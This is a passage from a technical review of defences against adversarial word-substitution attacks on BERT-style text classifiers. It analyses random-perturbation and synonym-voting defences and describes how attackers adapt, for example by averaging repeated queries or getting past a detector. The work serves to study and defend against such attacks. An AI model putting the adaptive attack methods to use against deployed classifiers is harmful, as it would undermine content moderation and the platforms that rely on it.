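and conclude that the defence succeeds if $k$ is greater than $a$. With 41 draws from a review of 200 words, the formula gives 0.205. This is the average number of edits that land on a particular word, counted over all 41 copies. It is not a probability either, since it would be 1.37 for a review of 30 words.

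The measured results do not follow the condition. According to Swenor and Kalita, FasterGeneticAlgorithm changes every word of a text. This is probably an overstatement, but if it were true, $a$ would be 200 in this example, far more than the 41 draws, and the proposition would give no guarantee. Yet accuracy under this attack was 82.8%, the highest the Increased Randomness Defense achieved.

Even with correct probabilities, both arguments would leave out a step, because they treat touching an altered word as undoing the attack. What an edit achieves depends on how the attacker altered the word:

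| Edit | On a misspelt word | On a word the attacker replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | May restore the original | Changes nothing if the new word is spelt correctly |
| Random synonym | Usually finds none, because WordNet does not list misspellings | Gives a third word, seldom the original |
| Deletion | Removes the word | Removes the word |

The original word returns only if a spelling correction succeeds or a synonym replacement happens to pick it. Deleting "crafty" removes a word that misled the classifier but does not restore the praise in "clever". Even a perfect repair changes only one copy, and the final label depends on the majority.

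### How often an edit reaches an altered word

If the defence picks words at random and may pick the same one twice, the chance that $k$ picks in a sentence of $m$ words include a particular word at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

In a 20-word sentence, five picks therefore have a 22.6% chance of selecting a given altered word at least once, and one pick has a 5% chance. The spelling corrector does nothing if the attacker's replacement is correctly spelt. If the three edits are equally likely, the defence has at most a 15.6% chance of changing or removing such a word with five edits, and at most a 3.3% chance with one.

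The Random Perturbations Defense thus leaves such a word as the attacker wrote it in at least 84% of the copies of its sentence. Averaging over seven copies cannot fix this, because most of them contain the same misleading word and tend to receive the same wrong label.

The figures are even less favourable to the Increased Randomness Defense. Suppose every sentence of a review contains one altered word. The random edit changes that word in only about two of the 41 copies. If the text has no misspellings, about 14 of the copies are identical to the sentences the attacker submitted, because the algorithm chose a spelling correction for them. The vote is therefore almost the same as a vote over the unedited sentences.

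The Increased Randomness Defense still did nearly as well as the Random Perturbations Defense, with an average accuracy of 79.1% compared with 80.6% over the six attacks other than Kuleshov's. On Kuleshov's attack it did better, despite making fewer edits. In each copy, it edits the words altered by the attack less than a quarter as often, so it should have recovered far fewer correct labels if editing those words were what restored the labels.

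Random edits can also help when they miss the altered words. If a sentence is only narrowly misclassified, changing any of its words may flip the label, and two or three copies can decide a close vote. But these effects are unlikely to raise accuracy from 1% to 80% with only one edit per sentence. Most of the recovery probably has another cause, and the experiment suggests two plausible ones.

### What splitting the review does by itself

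The attacks targeted a model that processed each review as a single text. Both defences process reviews sentence by sentence, which may undo much of an attack before any random edits.

Suppose a favourable review has ten sentences and an attacker changes words in the four most emphatic ones. A model that classifies the review as a whole may now label it negative. If the other six sentences still sound favourable, a sentence-by-sentence vote is still six to four for "positive", because the emphatic sentences the attacker targets count no more than the rest.

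The way the attacked model was trained may have made this easier. TextAttack's information page for the model gives a maximum length of 128 tokens for the training texts, roughly the first half of an average IMDB review. If the same limit applied during the attacks, only changes in that half could affect the model's label, so an attack that looks for the most harmful changes would have left the second half mostly unchanged. A vote over all the sentences would then start with about half of them intact.

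This explanation also fits the poor result on Kuleshov's attack, which replaces up to 30% of the words and so leaves few sentences untouched. However, such an attack would also be harder to cancel with random edits, so the result does not favour either explanation.

Sentence voting may well lower accuracy on ordinary reviews. A favourable review of a war film might spend six of its ten sentences on deaths and betrayals, and the vote could come out negative without any attack. Swenor and Kalita do not report accuracy on unaltered reviews with either defence switched on. The 80% is the classifier's accuracy without a defence.

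### Whether the attacked model also did the voting

Swenor and Kalita attacked a BERT model that TextAttack had fine-tuned on IMDB. They classified the copies with the sentiment-analysis "pipeline" of Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models and the software to run them. The pipeline is a ready-made program that can load many models, and they do not say which one it loaded. Their wording suggests that they used the same model for the attack and the classification, but several details suggest that they used two.

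*Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on NLP Models* (Swenor, 2022), a two-page summary of the same work, states that the 80% clean accuracy is the pipeline's. TextAttack reports a clean accuracy of 89.1% for the target model. If Swenor and Kalita measured the 80% on 100 reviews, a model with a true accuracy of 89.1% would score 80% or lower in only about one in 200 such samples.

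Another is the pipeline's default setting. According to Hugging Face's *Quick tour*, a user who does not name a model gets a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline* shows that this version returns the labels "negative" and "positive", as Swenor and Kalita describe. Its accuracy on such sentences is 91.3%, according to Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*. Lower accuracy on whole reviews would not be surprising.

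None of this is proof, because a user can also set the pipeline to load TextAttack's model. Swenor gives the address of a public repository with the programs and data, so others should be able to check.

If there were two models, the column without a defence shows how the attacks affected BERT, while the other columns show how DistilBERT classified the same texts. Texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool another, which researchers call a failure to transfer. In that case, DistilBERT might have labelled about 80% of the altered reviews correctly without any defence.

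Experiments on other models show that this is possible. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), an older recurrent network classified IMDB reviews that two attacks had altered to fool BERT. Without any defence, it correctly labelled 79.4% of the reviews from one attack and 82.9% from the other. These figures are close to those Swenor and Kalita attribute to random edits. Si and colleagues saw a similar recovery just by retraining BERT with a new random seed.

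Transfer fails less often on short texts. *VertAttack* (2024) reports results for 1,000 film-review texts from Rotten Tomatoes, averaged over several classifiers:

| Attack | Accuracy of the classifier attacked | Accuracy of other classifiers on the same texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 9.5% | 66.5% |
| TextBugger | 33.5% | 78.1% |

There is little direct evidence on whether attacks transfer to DistilBERT. In *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025), three altered sentences about a company's finances all fooled BERT and none fooled DistilBERT, but the sentences were very similar, so the result proves little. DistilBERT's close relationship to BERT might make transfer more likely, since *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) found that altered texts more often fool models of the same type. It also found that pre-trained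 models, such as BERT, resist transferred attacks better than other models do.

The damage an attack did to the undefended model barely predicts accuracy with a defence. PWWS and TextFooler cut the undefended model's accuracy to 0% and 1%, and DeepWordBug cut it only to 34%, yet accuracy under both defences was lowest against DeepWordBug. A change of model would explain this particularly well. If the attacks had found weaknesses specific to one BERT model, another model would classify the slightly odd reviews about as well as usual. Sentence voting could also produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't establish that the model changed.

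### The missing comparisons

Four further tests would show how much each part of the method contributes:

- Classifying the altered reviews whole, with the pipeline and no defence, would measure how well the attacks transfer. If accuracy were already near 80%, there would be almost nothing left for the defences to explain.
- A vote over the unedited sentences would separate the effect of splitting the review from the effect of the random edits.
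- Running both defences on the unaltered reviews would give their clean accuracy.
- Running the attacks against the defended system would turn the static evaluation into a targeted one.

The first three tests need no new attacks, only the stored reviews and a few more runs of the classifier. The fourth is the most demanding. All seven attacks stopped once they had fooled a model that classified the whole review at once, so none of them needed to change the labels of most sentences. An attacker who knew about the vote could spread the changes over more sentences until most of them were mislabelled.

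## Random synonyms and random words as a detector of altered text

The defences of Swenor and Kalita edit only a few words at a time, so most of an attacker's changes stay in place. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) presents a method, RS&V, that instead replaces most of the words in a review. It also detects altered text by flagging any text whose label changes after the random replacements. Unlike the Swenor and Kalita experiment, the paper's tests measure accuracy on ordinary texts with the defence on and include attacks against the defended system itself.

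### Twenty-five copies with random synonyms

RS&V works as follows:

1. Classify the text as it arrived.
2. List synonyms for each word, using WordNet and up to six neighbours from a table of word vectors. Leave out the most frequent words, such as "a" and "the".
3. Copy the text and replace a random 80% of the words in a film review, or 60% in a shorter text, each with a random synonym.
4. Repeat this until there are 25 copies, and classify each one.
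5. Add up the raw scores for each class over all the copies and take the class with the highest total.
6. If this class differs from the label in step 1, flag the text as altered.

With $z_c(x_i)$ for the raw score of class $c$ on copy $x_i$, the vote returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{25} z_c(x_i)$$

Adding scores is not the same as counting votes, because a confident copy weighs more than a doubtful one. Take the invented TextFooler example again, "A quaint film with a crafty script and a moving finale", which the classifier labels negative. With three copies and invented scores, the vote might go like this:

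| Copy | Score for positive | Score for negative |
|---|---|---|
| A quaint picture with a cunning script and a touching finale | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A charming movie with a crafty screenplay and a moving ending | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| An odd film with a sly script and a stirring close | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Two of the three copies look negative, but the total is clearly positive. RS&V therefore flags the review and returns "positive".

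The flag doesn't affect the label, since RS&V returns the result of the vote either way. A platform can still use the flag, for example to send suspicious reviews to a moderator. *VoteTRANS*, a later paper by Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, presents a detector that compares only the labels of a text and its altered copies, so it doesn't need the classifier's scores.

### Why replacing most of the words can undo an attack

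A word-replacement attack usually needs several replacements to flip a label, and it chooses each one to work with those already made. Wang, Xiong and He argue that random replacements break up this combination. They tested this on a small convolutional network, an older and simpler type of classifier than BERT. They took 1,000 items from AG's News that the network labelled correctly, altered them with TextFooler, and then hid random words in both the original and altered versions. With 40% of the words hidden, the network still labelled over 90% of the unaltered items correctly and recovered the correct label for about half of the altered ones. Using random synonyms instead recovered more, presumably because they preserve more of the meaning.

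RS&V's high replacement rate can remove most of the words an attack substitutes. TextFooler changes about 13 words in an average IMDB review. If all of these have synonyms and RS&V replaces 80% of them, only two or three remain in a typical copy.

RS&V seldom restores the original wording. In one published example, TextFooler had altered a news item about a flaw in web browsers. One of RS&V's copies of the item describes a flaw "that blue users at risk", but the vote across the copies still gave the correct topic.

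I am not convinced that the experiment shows any interaction between the replaced words. If each replacement lowers the score of the correct label by a fixed amount, regardless of the others, undoing one or two may be enough to restore that label, because the altered text lies just across the decision boundary. Hiding 40% of the words would then restore the correct label for many texts even without an interaction.

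Newer work suggests that altered texts are unstable throughout, not only at their most influential words. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, hid one word at a time and measured how far the text's embedding moved. They tested three datasets, three attacks and two successors of BERT. The embeddings of altered texts moved 1.93 times as far as those of unaltered texts when the hidden words were the most influential, and 1.88 times as far when they were chosen at random. A defence can therefore disturb an attack without knowing which words the attacker changed.

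Tuck and Verma trained a detector on these measurements. On test sets with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, it classified 76% to 97% correctly when it hid the most influential words. It did worst on BERT-Attack's changes to IMDB reviews. Unlike RS&V, the detector needs the classifier's weights and altered texts for training.

### Results on film reviews

Wang, Xiong and He compared RS&V with two earlier defences designed to find or undo the attacker's word changes. The older one, DISP, comes from *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). It uses one BERT model to mark words that look altered and another to estimate each original word's vector from the context. DISP then replaces each marked word with the word whose vector is closest to the estimate.

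Finding the altered words is the hard part. When Zhou and colleagues replaced words in IMDB reviews with close neighbours, DISP found only 21% of the replacements, and about 80% of the words it marked as altered were unaltered. DISP did much better on misspellings.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler clue, which is that attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. For PWWS on IMDB, the paper's averages correspond to about 990 occurrences in the training data for a replaced word and about 80 for its substitute. The paper's method, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), therefore exchanges every rare word for its most frequent near-synonym. In one example, PWWS had changed a "smart sweet" romantic comedy to an "impertinent odoriferous" one, and FGWS recovered both original words.

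FGWS flags a text if the exchange lowers the probability of its current label by more than a threshold. Mozes and colleagues set this threshold so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On the test sets, it flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDB reviews and 11.4% of unaltered SST-2 sentences.

The table shows accuracy with BERT on IMDB. The attacks altered 1,000 reviews. PSO searches by moving a population of altered texts towards its most successful members. HLA, described earlier, uses only the predicted labels.

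| Attack | No defence | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Genetic | 15.4% | 64.3% | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| PWWS | 26.7% | 63.7% | 79.5% | 88.2% |
| PSO | 5.6% | 68.7% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| TextFooler | 9.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 89.1% |
| HLA | 15.7% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 89.9% |

RS&V raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.5% to 89.1% without lowering clean accuracy. Its accuracy was within about four points of clean accuracy under all five attacks. But the evaluation was static, so some of the gain may come from small shifts near the decision boundary, as it did when Si and colleagues merely retrained BERT.

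Wang, Xiong and He varied the replacement rate and the number of copies on AG's News with the convolutional network. With no replacements, RS&V is the same as the undefended classifier. As the replacement rate increased to 60%, accuracy rose sharply on altered texts and fell slightly on clean ones. Accuracy on both was lowest with a single copy and stable from about ten copies onwards. The 25 copies in the main experiments are therefore probably more than necessary, at least for short news items.

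Accuracy on altered texts was highest when RS&V left the most frequent 2% of words unchanged. Protecting more words exempted more of the attacker's words from replacement, and accuracy fell.

### Attacks on the defended system

In their targeted evaluation, Wang, Xiong and He reran the five attacks against each defended system. They did this only for the convolutional network on AG's News, and they left out DISP because it required so much computation.

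| Attack | FGWS, static | FGWS, targeted | RS&V, static | RS&V, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost between 27 and 34 points, while RS&V lost fewer than four. FGWS follows a fixed rule, so an attacker can find replacements that pass it, for example by using only common words. However, Mozes and colleagues found in preliminary tests that attacks became much weaker when limited to equally frequent replacements. This may be why FGWS still did somewhat better than no defence.

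The size of the improvement against TextFooler is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the undefended network, 24.8% and 34.8%. The published average over the five attacks fits only 24.8%, so 34.8% is probably a misprint.

Wang, Xiong and He suspect that RS&V resists attacks because its answers vary at random, which makes good replacements hard to find. TextFooler's ranking of the words, for instance, depends partly on chance. But the attacks didn't account for this randomness. An attacker could send the same text several times and average the scores, which would remove much of it. The targeted figures therefore show that RS&V resists attacks designed for a classifier that always gives the same answer, but not how it would do against an attacker who expects random answers, or on film reviews.

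### Lower accuracy in another team's tests

Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, retested RS&V and FGWS with BERT and compared them with their own defence, RAPID. The attack in this table is TextFooler.

| Test set | Number of labels | No defence | FGWS | RS&V | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 4 | 50.5% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 13.6% | 54.5% | 58.1% | 70.5% |
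| SST-2 | 2 | 16.2% | 41.5% | 39.7% | 89.7% |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 21.8% | 61.5% | 55.7% | 94.0% |

RS&V did well on news but poorly on opinions. On SST-2, its accuracy was worse than chance. Yang and Li attribute this to the shortness of the texts, but items in AG's News are short as well. Perhaps the difference is that a one-sentence review may express its opinion in only one or two words. If an attacker changes "clever" to "crafty", a random synonym such as "sly" does not restore the praise, and the rest of the sentence may contain few other clues. A news item usually has several words that point to its topic, and a long film review repeats its opinion many times.

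Yang and Li may also have tuned RS&V less carefully than RAPID, since it was a competing method. Even so, the high accuracy on IMDB does not carry over to every kind of review.

### Reversing the label when there are only two

RAPID succeeds partly because some tasks have only two labels. If an attack flips a label that the classifier originally got right, detecting the attack is enough to correct the label, since the classifier's answer only has to be reversed.

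RAPID trains the classifier both to label texts and to recognise altered ones. When it flags a text, it uses the PWWS attack to change the label again. If there are only two labels, a successful attack on a wrongly labelled text always gives the right label. Among the TextFooler texts that RAPID correctly flagged, it restored the correct label for 99.9% on SST-2 and nearly all on Amazon, which both have two labels, compared with 96.8% on the four topics of AG's News and 93.5% on the ten topics of Yahoo! Answers. On the two-label datasets, reversing the label of each flagged text would have worked just as well and needed no extra queries.

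The same holds for RS&V on film reviews, because it flags a review exactly when the vote reverses the label. Write $a$ for clean accuracy, $b$ for accuracy under attack without a defence, and $R$ for the share of successful attacks that the defence detects. If the defence leaves all other labels alone, the accuracy it restores is

$$A = b + R\,(a - b)$$

For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, $a$ is 91.9%, $b$ is 9.5% and $A$ is 89.1%, which gives a detection rate $R$ of about 97%. This agrees with the separately reported F1 score for detection, 97.2%, but the two figures largely measure the same thing on this task, so they are not independent successes.

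Restored accuracy on its own can therefore mislead. A system that reversed every answer would correct all successful attacks on IMDB but label only about 8% of ordinary reviews correctly. Restored accuracy should be reported with a false-alarm rate or clean accuracy. RS&V's clean accuracy was high in its original experiments, at 92.1%.

RS&V often recovers the correct label of an altered text as well as detecting the change. On Yahoo! Answers, a flagged text has nine other possible labels, so knowing that the current one is wrong does not reveal the right one. In the experiments by Wang, Xiong and He, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on this dataset from 76.7% to 17.9%, and RS&V brought it back to 71.6%. RS&V recovered about 91% of the lost accuracy, not much less than on IMDB.

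### Unrelated words instead of synonyms

El Lel and colleagues (August 2025), in *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, replace words with any others from the training data's lexicon, not only synonyms. Their Lexicon-Based Random Substitute Model (LRSM) makes several copies of a review. In each copy, it gives every word except very common ones such as "the" a random number between 0 and 1, and replaces those with numbers below a threshold with random words from the lexicon. It then averages the classifier's predictions over all the copies.

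The best settings were usually a threshold of 0.33 and nine copies. Fewer than five copies gave too little variety, and 15 brought little further benefit. An earlier version favoured the words with the most influence on the label, on the assumption that an attacker would have changed those. It worked less well, and results improved steadily as the choice of words became more uniform.

The tests used 4,000 reviews each from IMDB and Yelp, half for tuning and half for testing. PWWS, TextFooler and BAE attacked three classifiers: BERT, a convolutional network and an older recurrent network. This gave 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. The attacks targeted the undefended classifiers, so the evaluation was static.

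On average, LRSM restored accuracy to 83.7%, compared with 75.66% for RS&V and 70.32% for FGWS. For BERT on IMDB, PWWS had cut accuracy from 93.5% to 4.4%, and LRSM raised it to 93%. However, RS&V beat LRSM in a few combinations, and both RS&V and FGWS had more success on Yelp.

Random words help even though they have nothing to do with the words they replace. In a review with 13 altered words, LRSM replaces only about four of them in each copy. Some of the new words will express an opinion of their own, but over nine copies the favourable and unfavourable ones should partly cancel out. The result fits the idea that the classification of an altered text is unstable, so almost any further change may restore the original one.

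El Lel and colleagues see RS&V and LRSM as two ends of a scale, since RS&V draws replacements from close synonyms and LRSM from the whole lexicon. Their comparison does not isolate this difference, because the published version of RS&V replaces 80% of the words in film reviews and uses 25 copies, while LRSM replaces about a third and uses nine. Replacing a third of the words with close synonyms, or 80% with random words, would show how much the choice of words matters.

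### Three defences combined

In the same study, El Lel and colleagues combine FGWS, RS&V and LRSM in the Word-Variant Voting Model (WVVM). Each defence rates the sentiment of a review between 0 and 1, and a small second classifier turns the three ratings into a final label. They tried three types of second classifier. The support vector classifier, which maximises the gap between the two classes, restored the most accuracy. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the ratings, had a very slightly higher average F1 score than the others. A random forest was close behind, with 90.77% restored accuracy and an F1 score of 85.56%.

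The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages, assuming that half of the test reviews were unaltered, as the design suggests. The false-alarm rate is then $R(1-P)/P$, where $R$ is the share of altered reviews that a defence detects and $P$ is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Defence | Restored accuracy | F1 score | Unaltered reviews flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
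| FGWS | 70.3% | 74% | 17% |
| RS&V | 75.7% | 76.8% | 20% |
| LRSM | 83.7% | 83% | 18% |
| WVVM, logistic regression | 91.7% | 86.3% | 20% |
| WVVM, support vector classifier | 93.2% | 86.2% | 23% |

The study's conclusion gives an F1 score of 93.2% for the logistic regression version, but its results section gives 86.26%. The higher figure matches the restored accuracy of the support vector classifier, so the two were probably mixed up.

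The estimated false-alarm rates are far too high for routine use, and those for RS&V are surprising. The F1 score published for its original experiment with BERT on IMDB implies a false-alarm rate of only about 2%. Different classifiers and datasets may explain some of the gap, but RS&V also kept almost all of a convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB. The newer study probably ran RS&V with different settings or a poorer list of synonyms. LRSM's lead is less impressive if RS&V was not working properly.

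With two labels, WVVM's restored accuracy is close to the share of altered reviews it detects. Both are 93.17% for the support vector classifier, and for LRSM they are 83.7% and 83.6%. El Lel and colleagues note that WVVM usually exceeded the classifier's original accuracy on unaltered reviews. They suggest that LRSM, which also did this in some cases, corrects some of the classifier's own mistakes. But a false-alarm rate of 23% would mean that WVVM was right more often about altered reviews than about ordinary ones. A system that only judged sentiment should be more accurate on ordinary reviews, so it seems more likely that WVVM reverses labels too readily.

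Another drawback of WVVM is that, unlike random input defences, it needs examples of attacks. Its second classifier was trained on reviews altered by PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, and the test reviews came from the same three attacks, so its performance against an unfamiliar attack is unknown. El Lel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about either defence could adapt to it, and that combining defences helps little if they share weaknesses. They also mention the computation required, which is greatest for WVVM because it has to run all three.

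Most reviews on a real platform are unaltered, so false alarms matter more there than in a balanced test. If attackers had altered 10 of 1,000 reviews, WVVM with the support vector classifier would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 230 others. About one in 25 flagged reviews would be altered.

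## What happens when the attacker queries the randomised system

RS&V lost little accuracy when Wang, Xiong and He attacked it directly, but those attacks did not account for its random answers. An attacker who accounts for them can average several answers to the same text, or keep sending the text until the system makes a mistake. How well a random input defence works against such an attacker depends largely on how many queries the attacker can make.

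### Random changes after and during an attack

Wang and colleagues, who also built the anomaly detector described earlier, tested four random changes on SST-2 sentences with BERT, running a spelling corrector before each change. The examples below come from a sentence that praises "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical from India".

| Change | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | Replaces 25% of the words with random synonyms from WordNet | "music" becomes "euphony" |
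| Random adverbs | Inserts neutral adverbs before verbs | "exquisitely blends" becomes "exquisitely newly blends" |
| Language-model suggestions | Replaces a random part of the sentence with a language model's guess | "India" becomes "China" |
| Back-translation | Translates the sentence into another language and back | "high-spirited" becomes "spirited" |

In the first test, a static evaluation, four attacks altered the sentences to fool plain BERT, and the researchers then applied one random change to each altered text. In the second, a targeted evaluation, each time the attacker sent a text, they changed it randomly before passing it to BERT. The table shows accuracy under attack for two of the four random changes. SCPN, the only attack here that the report has not yet described, paraphrases whole sentences.

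| Attack | No defence | Synonyms, after the attack | Synonyms, during it | Back-translation, after | Back-translation, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 19.8% | 68.5% | 63.6% | 72.1% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 59.6% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 35.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 8.5% |
| SCPN | 71.8% | 81.8% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 72.8% |
| Average | 34.9% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.2% | 43.8% |

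Accuracy is usually lower in a targeted evaluation than in a static one, but with random synonyms average accuracy rose by more than ten points. It also rose with random adverbs and language-model suggestions, from about 63% to between 67% and 68%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the misleading scores that the attacker receives. If the defence replaces "gorgeous" with a weaker synonym just as TextFooler deletes "India" to measure its importance, the probability drops and "India" looks important. TextFooler then spends queries trying to replace an unimportant word. In the static test, the attacks received exact scores from plain BERT, so they could choose their words well.

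DeepWordBug did slightly better when it queried the randomised system than it had in the static test, where its texts were finished before the system saw them. It uses scores only to rank the words and then picks each misspelling at random, so noise probably misleads it less. It can also keep misspelling words until the defended system makes a mistake, whereas in the static test it stopped as soon as plain BERT made one. SCPN's results barely changed, presumably because it does not make its changes one word at a time.

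Back-translation went from the best of the four defences to the worst. Against TextFooler and BERT-Attack, it was no better than no defence. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the translation program is itself a neural network that attackers can fool. Another, simpler reason may be that translation software often gives the same output for the same input, in which case back-translation is not random. The attacker then gets consistent answers and can attack the translator and BERT as one system. FGWS, which also follows a fixed rule, lost about 30 points when attackers could query it.

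### Randomising only suspicious texts

Replacing words with random synonyms lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.6% to 90.5%. To avoid this loss, Wang and colleagues used the anomaly detector to check each incoming text and replaced words only in those that looked altered. They also trained BERT on sentences with random synonyms to reduce errors on ordinary texts that the detector flagged by mistake.

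The table compares this framework with other defences against the TextFooler attack. Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data, while SAFER classifies many copies of the input text, each with words replaced by random synonyms.

| Defence | MR, clean | MR, attack | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% | 92.6% | 36.2% | 92.4% | 12.4% |
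| Adversarial training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.1% | 48.2% | 92.2% | 34.2% |
| DISP | 82.0% | 42.2% | 91.1% | 69.9% | 91.7% | 82.0% |
| SAFER | 79.0% | 55.4% | 90.8% | 75.1% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Detector and random synonyms | 86.4% | 66.2% | 92.4% | 72.3% | 92.3% | 89.2% |

The framework kept almost all of BERT's clean accuracy and did best under attack on MR and IMDB. It also helped against attacks that the detector was not trained on. On IMDB, it raised accuracy from 12.5% to 77.4% under TextBugger and from 14.1% to 82.7% under the genetic attack.

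The detector weakens protection somewhat, because altered texts that it misses reach BERT without random changes. On SST-2, the framework averaged 70.2% across the four attacks, while replacing words in every text, with the same extra training, averaged 73.1%.

An attacker who had a copy of the detector could exploit this gap much further. When TextFooler also had to get past the detector, it still succeeded on 41.9% of the IMDB reviews that plain BERT had labelled correctly. The framework would pass such reviews to BERT unchanged, so its accuracy would be roughly

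$$92.4\% \times (1 - 0.419) \approx 54\%$$

instead of 89.2%. This is only an estimate, since the framework's version of BERT had extra training and might resist some of these texts. The same calculation gives about 66% for DeepWordBug and 76% for BERT-Attack, also below the 80.5% and 85.4% that Wang and colleagues measured for the framework. On the short MR sentences, however, only TextFooler would gain from avoiding the detector.

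### Averaging several answers

Researchers who attack image classifiers have a standard method for random defences, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker stops aiming at a single random answer and aims at the average answer over all the random changes the defence might make. Write $t$ for a random change drawn from the set $T$ and $f(t(x))$ for the classifier's output on the changed input. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attack then works on

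$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x))$$

For images, the attacker estimates how this average would change with each pixel, using a sample of random changes at every step. Text can't be changed in such small amounts, but an attacker can still average the scores. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an even simpler method, in which the attacker sends each probe repeatedly and discards those that get inconsistent answers. This raised the attacker's success rate by 16.7%.

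Wang and colleagues adapted EOT to TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The adapted attacks make five randomly changed versions of each candidate text, get a score for each version and use the average. The table shows accuracy under attack with and without averaging.

| Test set | TextFooler, single answers | TextFooler, average of five | BERT-Attack, single answers | BERT-Attack, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
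| MR | 66.2% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 53.1% |
| SST-2 | 72.3% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 59.3% |
| IMDB | 89.2% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 82.6% |

Wang and colleagues say the defence in this test consisted of random synonyms. But the figures without averaging are identical to those for the full framework, so the detector was probably active too.

They suggest reasons why averaging gained so little. An image can be varied slightly in endless ways, but a sentence has a limited number of sensible rewordings, and few of these may survive most random changes. Averaging also helps attacks on images by giving a better estimate of the direction in which to change the pixels, whereas attacks on text try out words one after another and use no such direction. In their view, averaging can therefore only filter out texts that fooled the system by luck.

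The limited number of rewordings cannot explain everything, because averaging gained the least on IMDB, where a 215-word film review has far more possible rewordings than a single sentence. Averaging should weed out lucky successes and also make TextFooler's word ranking more reliable, because that ranking depends on differences between scores, and noise can easily reverse a small difference.

In the invented review about the charming film, deleting "charming" lowered the probability by 0.18 and deleting "clever" by 0.11. Suppose that random changes now add an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each answer, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The average of $k$ answers has an error of only $0.1/\sqrt{k}$. The attacker then ranks the two words in the wrong order this often:

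| Answers averaged | Error per score | Chance of ranking the words wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.022 | 1.3% |

Averaging five answers therefore removes only about half of the noise. Five is also a small number by the standards of research on images. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as typical and argues that an attacker needs enough samples for the average to be accurate. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten, after finding no significant gain from more. In *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the number of samples from five to 20 lowered a defended image classifier's accuracy by about six points when the attacker could change the pixels only very slightly, and by about 19 points when larger changes were possible.

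More samples do not guarantee a strong test. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), a standard set of image attacks with ten samples per step was less effective than an attack designed for the random defence.

Some image attacks succeed without averaging. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated five earlier tests in which attackers had averaged between 10 and 1,000 samples per step. With one sample per step, and in some tests more or smaller steps, the attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, because the random errors largely cancelled out over many steps. TextFooler lacks this advantage because it scores each word once and does not revisit it. Averaging probably matters more for a greedy attack on text than for an attack on images, so using five samples is a weak test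 of what an informed attacker could do.

### Noise inside the model

A system can also randomise its answers without changing the text. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) replaces the last layer of a trained classifier with five small classifiers and combines their scores with weights that vary at random. An attacker who compares two wordings therefore gets answers from two slightly different models. Le, Park and Lee tested it on film reviews, hate speech and clickbait, and report that it raised accuracy under 14 black-box attacks by 15% to 70% in relative terms, with little change in the average F1 score on ordinary texts.

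*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler method, AdvFooler, which adds random numbers to the vectors that pass between the layers of the model. It needs no training, and the defender can adjust the amount of noise continuously, whereas replacing even one word may change the score a lot.

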